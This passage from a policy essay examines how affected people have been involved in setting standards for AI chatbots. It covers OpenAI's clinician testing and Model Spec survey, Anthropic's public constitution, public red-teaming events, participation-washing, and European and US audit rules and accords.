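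Keyes, Stevens and Wernimont wanted more regulation and cared less about making the datasets more diverse. They thought ethicists and advocates for immigrants, child welfare and other marginalised groups should write the policies. That would take the decision away from the agencies, but the people with a say would still mostly be people who aren't in the photographs.

### Clinicians in OpenAI's mental health tests

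When OpenAI revised how ChatGPT handles mental health conversations in October 2025, more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped. They wrote ideal replies to difficult prompts, rated the safety of replies from different models and advised the company on its approach.

Clinicians can supply knowledge that is hard to get from a random sample. OpenAI estimated that about 0.01% of messages contained possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a sample of 700,000 messages would include about 70 of them. If a new model failed on one in ten of those, the sample would contain about seven failures. A psychiatrist who has treated hundreds of psychotic patients can write many more realistic test messages than the sample would provide.

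The study's forecasts for known failures also depend on few cases. One of its 20 categories covers replies that mirror, reinforce or escalate delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs. Williams and colleagues forecast 3.1 such replies per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, slightly fewer than the 3.5 they had measured for GPT-5.2, but the actual rate was 5.2 per 100,000. If the forecast came from about 200,000 replies, it was based on about six failures.

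Agreement between clinicians was 71 to 77%, so two of them would disagree about roughly one reply in four. That figure doesn't measure how often patients would disagree with all of them. For example, two psychiatrists might approve a reply that urges a person to call an ambulance, but someone police once took to hospital by force might stop talking as soon as they read it.

OpenAI's announcement does not list people who had been psychotic, suicidal or dependent on a chatbot among those who wrote or rated replies. Some may have answered questions in the user research it mentions, and some of the clinicians have probably been patients. It is unclear whether OpenAI has since given such people a larger role.

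### When someone else can speak for them

Some people can't be asked. Investigators don't know the names of many children in the images they seize, and contacting those they have identified could force a child to relive the abuse. Someone in the middle of a manic episode can't help decide what counts as a failure. If developers listened only to people who can speak for themselves, they would ignore some of those in the greatest danger. A proxy, someone who speaks on another person's behalf, is much better than nobody.

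Agencies and companies can use proxies, such as advocates, to avoid asking people they could easily reach. The State Department has visa applicants' addresses and a form they are filling in anyway, so it could ask them what they think about the use of their photographs, and no advocate would need to guess. But people who want a visa may not feel free to refuse. An advocate could help by demanding that a refusal never affect the application, so that applicants could answer for themselves.

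Children at a border may be unable to consent to the use of their data, and may have no parent or guardian to consent for them. Biometric Update's *DHS biometrics collected from migrant kids could solve FRT training dataset shortfalls* describes a dispute in 2024 over using migrant children's faces in research on how faces age. According to figures in the article, 339,234 children arrived at the border between the United States and Mexico in 2022. If even 1% of them had been enrolled, the dataset would have been far larger than nearly any other collection of real children's faces for such research. Rights groups said that children under such pressure couldn't consent. Homeland Security answered that it operates all its technologies within the law. About 150,000 of the children had arrived without a parent or guardian, and an agency that wants their photographs is poorly placed to consent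 on their behalf.

A proxy therefore needs to know the people concerned and be somewhat independent of whoever wants the data. Clinicians know how psychosis develops, but a company that picks its own clinicians can stop inviting the critical ones. A relative knows the person better than a doctor does, and for many adults who can't communicate, that knowledge may be the best available guide to what they would want. But Dana wants the chatbot to send her friend to a human, which her friend may not want. A relative of a child in an abuse image may be the abuser. Child welfare advocates are usually more independent, but one who opposes all face recognition might block a test that would help police find victims.

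People who have been through something similar can often take part. Adults who survived such abuse as children could discuss the use of the images without anyone identifying the child in a particular picture. People who have recovered from a psychotic episode could describe which replies would have made it worse. Some psychiatric patients already write down, while they are well, how they want doctors to treat them in their next crisis. Recovered patients' views may have changed, and people who never recovered might disagree with them. Still, with recovered patients' help, developers would need clinicians mainly for what patients can't be expected to know, such as whether a reply about stopping a medicine is dangerous.

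People should speak for someone else only until that person can speak for themselves. A child welfare advocate might reasonably agree to let Homeland Security test software on a picture of a seven-year-old girl, because the test could help find other children. If the girl asks the department at twenty to stop using the picture, her decision should replace the advocate's.

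## What power affected people have had in practice

Since 2023 AI companies and their partners have invited thousands of people to vote on rules for chatbots, rank replies or attack models in public. Such an invitation can carry a lot of power or none. Four questions help to tell which:

- Who set the agenda?
- Who took part?
- What changed because of them?
- Who could overrule them?

What people are asked about also matters. Rules for a model's behaviour describe the kind of reply developers should aim for, while an evaluation standard defines which replies count as failures and how many failures are acceptable. The best-known exercises have mostly asked the public about behaviour.

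### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trains them partly on a "constitution", a written list of principles that a model uses to judge and revise its own replies. In an influential early experiment in 2023, the company's researchers and their partners drew up a second constitution with the public's help. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), their paper on the experiment, describes a growing consensus that developers should not be the only people to decide how language models behave.

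About 1,000 American adults, a sample meant to represent the country by age, gender, income and region, voted on draft principles for an AI model and could add their own. The researchers trained one model on the resulting list and another on the company's own list. The model trained on the public's list showed less bias on nine social dimensions, such as age and religion, and did about as well as the other model on tests of language and maths.

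Participants had some influence over the agenda because they could add principles, but Anthropic controlled the rest. According to *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Gray and colleagues, 2024), the developers kept only principles with high agreement and dropped controversial ones, such as those on whether a model should put individual or collective good first.

The filter is understandable, since nobody can train a model to follow two opposite principles. But like a majority vote among raters, it can override the few people who know a risk from experience.

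The documented effect on a product is small. In its 2024 model card for Claude 3, Anthropic said it had taken one principle from Collective Constitutional AI, its exercise in gathering public input. The principle encourages respect for disability rights. Participants couldn't require Anthropic to adopt that principle or any other, and the company didn't ask them whether to release the model.

### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

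OpenAI's exercise was more international but gave participants less influence over the agenda. The company publishes a Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies with around 1,000 people. Its *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reported on a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All participants had to be able to read English.

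Each participant saw five to 20 invented prompts, which OpenAI had chosen because people might reasonably disagree about the best reply. They ranked four replies to each prompt, explained their ranking, scored grading criteria that OpenAI had written and added criteria of their own. OpenAI then had a model rank the same replies according to the Model Spec, which participants didn't review.

The model and the participants agreed about 80% of the time. OpenAI describes the data as pairwise preferences, so this probably means that they agreed on about five of the six possible pairs among four replies, compared with three expected from guessing. This is weaker evidence of public support for the Model Spec than it looks, because the model had already learned from data on human preferences, which OpenAI says likely influenced how it interpreted the document. Some of the agreement might have appeared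 regardless of what was in the Model Spec.

Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI used two methods to turn these disagreements into proposals. In the automated method, a model looked for patterns, drafted new wording and tested whether it brought the rankings closer together. In the other, a researcher read the participants' answers and wrote the proposals, and a model checked whether their explanations supported the proposals. The researcher noticed, for example, that participants would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed.

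OpenAI staff then weighed the proposals against product plans, safety policy and risks such as mass manipulation. The company adopted some, postponed others and set others aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. It acknowledges that it didn't check the final proposals with participants, and that a process with so many automated parts may not be legitimate enough.

If Ines had taken part, she could have ranked the warmest reply to a lonely user last, explained why, and written a criterion such as "suggests calling someone". But OpenAI would have decided whether to include any prompts from a lonely user. A model or a researcher would have combined her answers with other people's, and she would have had to look for the result in the company's announcement.

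The survey concerned model behaviour, but it came closer to an evaluation standard than Anthropic's exercise did because participants wrote the kind of criteria a grader needs. A change to the Model Spec can also affect tests indirectly, since OpenAI uses the document as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance, according to its *Our approach to the Model Spec*. But participants judged replies in isolation. OpenAI notes that they could, for instance, approve of erotica without considering children's safety or emotional reliance. Ranking four replies also can't show how many bad replies in 100,000 a person would tolerate.

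In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it is still investing in collective alignment. Letting participants choose the questions would be one way to improve on the 2025 survey. A transcript on the website of PDIS, a Taiwanese government office for digital innovation, describes an online forum connected with OpenAI whose agenda 1,000 American survey participants helped set. Helping to set the agenda is a real power, although it doesn't oblige a company to act on the forum's conclusions.

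### Public red-teaming

People who take part in public red-teaming help to make test material by looking for bad replies, whereas people who take surveys say which replies they prefer. The best-known red-teaming event took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a computer security conference in Las Vegas. The White House had announced that leading developers would take part. The organisers counted 2,244 participants, who held more than 17,000 conversations with eight models.

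Other events had different participants and purposes. In July 2023, Adversarial Nibbler began collecting publicly submitted prompts that made image generators produce unsafe pictures. In January 2024, the AI Democracy Project had experts test how five leading models handled election misinformation. A month later, an event in the Greenwood district of Tulsa, Oklahoma, combined red-teaming with trying out uses of AI in "key areas of Black life".

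The AI Democracy Project probably came closest to giving outsiders control of an evaluation standard, since people outside the companies tested the models on a subject of their own choosing. But it relied on experts, and the developers were free to disagree with the verdicts. At DEF CON, participants worked on challenges the organisers had prepared. They could show that a model failed but had no say over how rare such failures had to be before a company released its next model.

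Developers can learn from thousands of recorded failures, but outsiders can rarely trace a later improvement to any of them. An industry practitioner has similarly complained that nobody outside the companies knows how clicking a chatbot's thumbs-down button affects retraining. The companies also largely control who may test their models. American law gives little protection to people who test models in good faith outside an organised event, and a company can suspend their accounts or sue them for breaking its terms.

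### What the public can judge

Organisers of these events want two kinds of feedback from the public. They use instrumental feedback to improve a system, by reducing broad worries to things engineers can measure. For example, when a participant finds a manipulative reply, engineers turn it into a test item, a rule or a change in a failure rate. With deliberative feedback, the same reply starts a broader discussion about whether companies should sell companionship at all, who profits from it and who should answer for the harm.

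Adversarial Nibbler was almost entirely instrumental, the Greenwood event leaned towards deliberation, and DEF CON mixed the two. An event can serve both purposes, but each requires something different from the company. Engineers can act on a manipulative reply without telling anyone, whereas a discussion of who should answer for the harm achieves little unless someone at the company has to respond.

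How much weight such discussions deserve depends on what the public can judge. Two Americans, the journalist Walter Lippmann and the philosopher John Dewey, disagreed about this in the 1920s. Lippmann thought modern life was too complicated for citizens to hold an informed opinion on every public question, and admitted that he couldn't find the time himself. He thought the public could insist on having rules and could support or oppose the people who enforced them, but should leave the content of the rules to specialists. For the loneliness test, this would mean that users could demand a published limit and protest when a company exceeded it, but specialists would define emotional reliance and set the limit.

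Dewey agreed that experts should do the investigating, but he thought people could judge what the findings meant for their common concerns without being able to produce them. Someone wearing a shoe knows that it pinches, even if the shoemaker knows best how to fix it. So engineers could tell Ines that a model encourages dependence in 32.1 of every 100,000 replies, and she could help decide whether that was tolerable. Dewey warned that government by experts becomes an oligarchy that serves the few if the masses can't tell the experts what they need.

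Lippmann's view seems right for sampling and grading. One participant in Greenwood thought that most people in the room were beginners and that the event gave them too much at once, like feeding "caviar to a baby". Dewey's view is more convincing for definitions and limits, where much of the relevant knowledge is about people's own lives.

Dewey also saw that a scattered public would have difficulty recognising itself as a public and working out what it wanted. Surveys do little about this, because each person answers alone. At an in-person event, people can at least discover that others have also had a chatbot make them feel guilty for logging off.

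### Participation-washing and unpaid work

Critics use the term "participation-washing" for consultation that makes an organisation look open while it keeps all the power. As Suresh and colleagues summarise it, Sloane and colleagues' *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* separates three practices that often share the name "participation":

- participation as work, such as training a model on people's data without consent or payment
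- participation as consultation, such as a single focus group
- participation as justice, a lasting relationship in which communities help to decide whether and how anyone builds a model.

Replaying Ines's message is a form of participation as work, if it is participation at all. The surveys by Anthropic and OpenAI are consultation, and the danger is that a company presents them as something more. For example, a developer that has already decided to release a very warm chatbot could survey people, find that most like warm replies and announce that the public had chosen this behaviour. Birhane and colleagues, who favour participation, also worry that powerful organisations will co-opt it. They suggest asking how far a project empowers participants, what they get in return and how long the relationship lasts.

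OpenAI's survey does badly on two of those criteria, power and duration, but it would be unfair to call it a mere show. The company published the data, admitted that its choice of prompts had shaped the answers, and said it had rejected some of what participants wanted. Outsiders can't know whether it would have made the same changes without the survey. A company could make this easier to judge by announcing beforehand which results would lead it to change a rule, much as Williams and colleagues filed their forecasts before the outcome.

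In *Democratic Perspectives and Institutional Capture of Crowdsourced Evaluations* (2024), sarin and Bao also criticise evaluations whose makers call them democratic because anyone can contribute. On the website Chatbot Arena, for example, visitors compare replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Voters don't discuss the replies, so they can't change each other's minds or organise around a shared objection. Companies can easily use the votes to train their models. The voters' work makes the product more valuable, but they get little control over how the company uses it.

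Visitors to Chatbot Arena can try leading models for free, and some crowdsourced evaluations pay contributors. But sarin and Bao point out that making such evaluations more democratic could also make them more exploitative. Suppose 20 people who used to depend on a chatbot met for ten two-hour discussions. They would probably produce a much better definition of emotional reliance than thousands of clicks could, but they would also have given the company 400 hours of intimate and perhaps painful work. Paying them would help, but sarin and Bao argue that the arrangement becomes less exploitative only as contributors gain real power over how companies develop and deploy the models.

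### Participation in specific fields

Suresh and colleagues think affected people won't get this power as long as they participate only at the level of the general model, a limit they call the "participatory ceiling". They reviewed public-input exercises, red-teaming and the ratings people give to train models, and found that most left participants with little power.

One reason is that developers have little incentive to share control. Companies exist mainly to protect their shareholders' interests, they have often denied liability for what people do with their products, and a partnership with an advocacy group exposes them to criticism. The other reason is that developers want general models to work for everyone, whereas people know most about their own circumstances. This would be true even of a company willing to share control, or of a university or government that built its own model.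 A high-school teacher, for example, may struggle to say whether "being respectful" matters more than "conveying clear intentions", but she could say a lot about the risks of a particular tutoring program in her classroom.

The proposed solution uses terms from carpentry. The general model is the foundation. Nonprofits, unions or local governments would own the "subfloor" above it, which consists of data, audits and rules for one field, such as healthcare or journalism. The "surface" is a particular tool in a particular place.

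They illustrate this with software that transcribes conversations between doctors and patients. A patient organisation in a mostly Black community could collect recordings of African American Language, and Black midwives could help identify the harms that an audit should look for. An organisation of Asian American immigrants could do the same for the accents and health risks in its community. The two organisations could then adapt a speech model together and audit it for both sets of harms. Each clinic and its patients would decide whether they wanted the tool. In this example, affected people help write the evaluation standard, which neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's participants did.

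A subfloor could also put pressure on the company that makes the foundation model. Writers and publishers organised through a media union such as the NewsGuild might be able to force a developer to pay for the use of their articles, which a single writer can't do. Similarly, a developer can easily ignore one clinic that dislikes a model's error rate, but not 300 clinics that refuse to buy the model until it passes their audit.

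All of these cases are hypothetical, although Suresh and colleagues based them on real organisations and discussed them with experts in each field. They also acknowledge that powerful companies could take over a subfloor, that the work could fall on people who are already short of time, and that having several layers could make it unclear who is responsible when a chatbot encourages someone to harm themselves.

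The larger problem for the loneliness test is that Ines uses the developer's own chatbot directly, not through a clinic or school. Peer-support groups, relatives and clinicians could still write a shared test for emotional reliance. Schools and makers of companion apps could agree to use only models that pass it, and they would have some influence as paying customers. But Ines would benefit only if the developer decided to apply the same test to its own product.

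### The power to halt a deployment

The strongest demand is that affected people be able to stop a company from deploying a system. Participation as justice implies something like this, since communities can't help decide whether anyone builds a model unless the answer can be no. Suresh and colleagues propose a local version, in which communities can refuse a tool and the people closest to the setting control its use.

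Some websites where artists share their work have already banned AI-generated images after their members protested. The artists had this power because the sites depend on them. None of the exercises by Anthropic, OpenAI or the organisers at DEF CON gave participants comparable power over a release.

A right to refuse is much easier to defend for one clinic than for everyone. If patients at a clinic reject a transcription tool, they bear most of the consequences, and the clinic next door can still use it. A panel that blocked a new chatbot would also decide for millions of people who might want it, including some for whom it would be safer than the old model. But local refusal doesn't help people like Dana, whose friend uses the chatbot at home. Representatives could instead be allowed to delay a release until the company had answered their objections in public, up to a fixed limit of, say,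 60 days. This would give them some bargaining power without letting a few people block a better model indefinitely.

### Who has a seat under current rules

Lawmakers and companies are deciding who will check AI systems and by what standards. The table compares the main European and American arrangements. A "seat" means a place on a body that writes the standards or checks whether companies meet them.

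| Arrangement | Seat for users or affected people | Right to comment | Right to complain |
|---|---|---|---|
| European standards under the AI Act | Consumer groups and trade unions, without a vote | Yes, on draft standards | To a national authority, about breaches of the Act |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | None on the team of authors | Civil society groups could comment on drafts | None in the code for ordinary users |
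| California's SB 813 | None guaranteed | The state consults consumer, labour and civil society groups "as appropriate" | None in the law |
| California's AB 1405 | None | On any regulations the state proposes | Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct |
| Illinois's SB 315 | None | None in the official summary | Protection for employees who report violations, but no private right to sue |
| White House accord | None reported | None reported | None reported |
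| Embedded-evaluator pledges | None reported | None reported | None reported |

European standard-setting gives organised groups the most say. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, companies that follow the official standards are presumed to comply with the parts of the law those standards cover. Those writing the standards must seek "balanced representation of interests" and the effective participation of everyone with a stake. Two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, do most of the standards work. European consumer groups and trade unions can send experts and comment, but the national standards bodies hold the votes. Companies can also afford to send engineers to years of technical meetings more easily than a charity for lonely people can. The Act gives affected people's organisations a right to be heard, which is more than any AI company's survey has given them, but it doesn't let them share in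 the decisions.

The code of practice applies more directly to chatbots like Ines's because it covers general-purpose models. Thirteen independent experts wrote it, with comments from more than 1,000 stakeholders, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Article 56 of the AI Act says that civil society organisations may support the drafting of such codes. Model developers also had their own workshops with the experts, and each developer could decide whether to sign the code. Under Article 89, businesses that build products on a general-purpose model can complain to the Commission's AI Office about its developer. The article doesn't give Ines that right, but she can complain to a national authority if she thinks a company has broken the Act.

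### Audit laws in California and Illinois

California adopted two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. The first, SB 813, creates a category of auditors called independent verification organisations. According to an analysis on the California State Assembly website, an earlier version would have set up a state commission to publish standards for assessing AI systems. That commission would have been an obvious place to give the public seats. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), instead gives an existing state agency until January 2028 to develop application requirements and criteria for deciding whether an auditor qualifies. The auditors propose their own metrics and methods when they apply.

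The agency must hold working groups on the standards, and the law reserves places in them for engineers from competing AI companies and for AI safety experts. The agency may add other people. Consumer, labour and civil society groups appear only in a longer list of bodies that the agency consults "as appropriate". So the law guarantees AI companies a part in discussing how they will be checked, but guarantees no comparable role to the people their products affect. The law's effect is also limited because no company has to hire one of these auditors. In a press release on the California State Senate website, the office of the law's author, Jerry McNerney, describes the framework as voluntary.

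The second law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone who audits a company's compliance with California's AI laws must register with the state from January 2029. Members of the public will be able to report an auditor's misconduct online, and the state may investigate and remove the auditor from the register. If Ines learned that an auditor had a financial interest in the company it was checking, she could report the auditor. But she might never find out, because auditors must give their reports to the company and the law doesn't require anyone to publish them. She also couldn't use the reporting system to object to the company's definition of emotional reliance.

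Illinois will require large developers of the most advanced AI models to undergo an independent audit every year under SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that the requirement begins in January 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that neither California's nor New York's law on such models requires such audits.

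According to the official summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the Act sets rules for publishing audit results, so the public should learn some of what audits find, though some information is exempt from the state's freedom-of-information law. The Act protects employees who report violations in good faith, but people harmed by a model can't sue under it. Protecting employees makes sense because they know the most about what happens inside a company. Users still depend on those employees to report harms that the employees themselves may never have experienced.

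The Illinois law also focuses on risks very different from loneliness. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, a catastrophic risk involves a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than a billion dollars in damage. The Act lists the kinds of conduct that count, beginning with expert-level help in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A chatbot could encourage an unhealthy attachment in thousands of people every day without meeting this definition. An auditor could therefore find that a developer met all its duties on catastrophic risk without looking at how its model treats Ines.

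### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

The most recent arrangements are voluntary. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord on safety. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. A company could appoint someone harmed by a chatbot to its committee, but none of the reported commitments requires this. The accord isn't legally enforceable, so users couldn't go to court if a company broke a promise.

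Earlier that month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He committed Anthropic to doing this, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Embedded evaluators might see the original conversations, the graders' instructions and the forecasts before a release, which almost no outsider can do. They could find out, for example, whether a company had quietly narrowed its definition of emotional reliance.

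But evaluators who are independent of a company don't necessarily represent its users. An expert in cyberattacks or biological weapons may know no more about dependence on chatbots than the company's engineers. For affected people to gain a say through these pledges, evaluators would need permission to consult them, show them enough evidence for a discussion, and publish their objections. The companies will decide much of this when they set the terms of evaluators' access.
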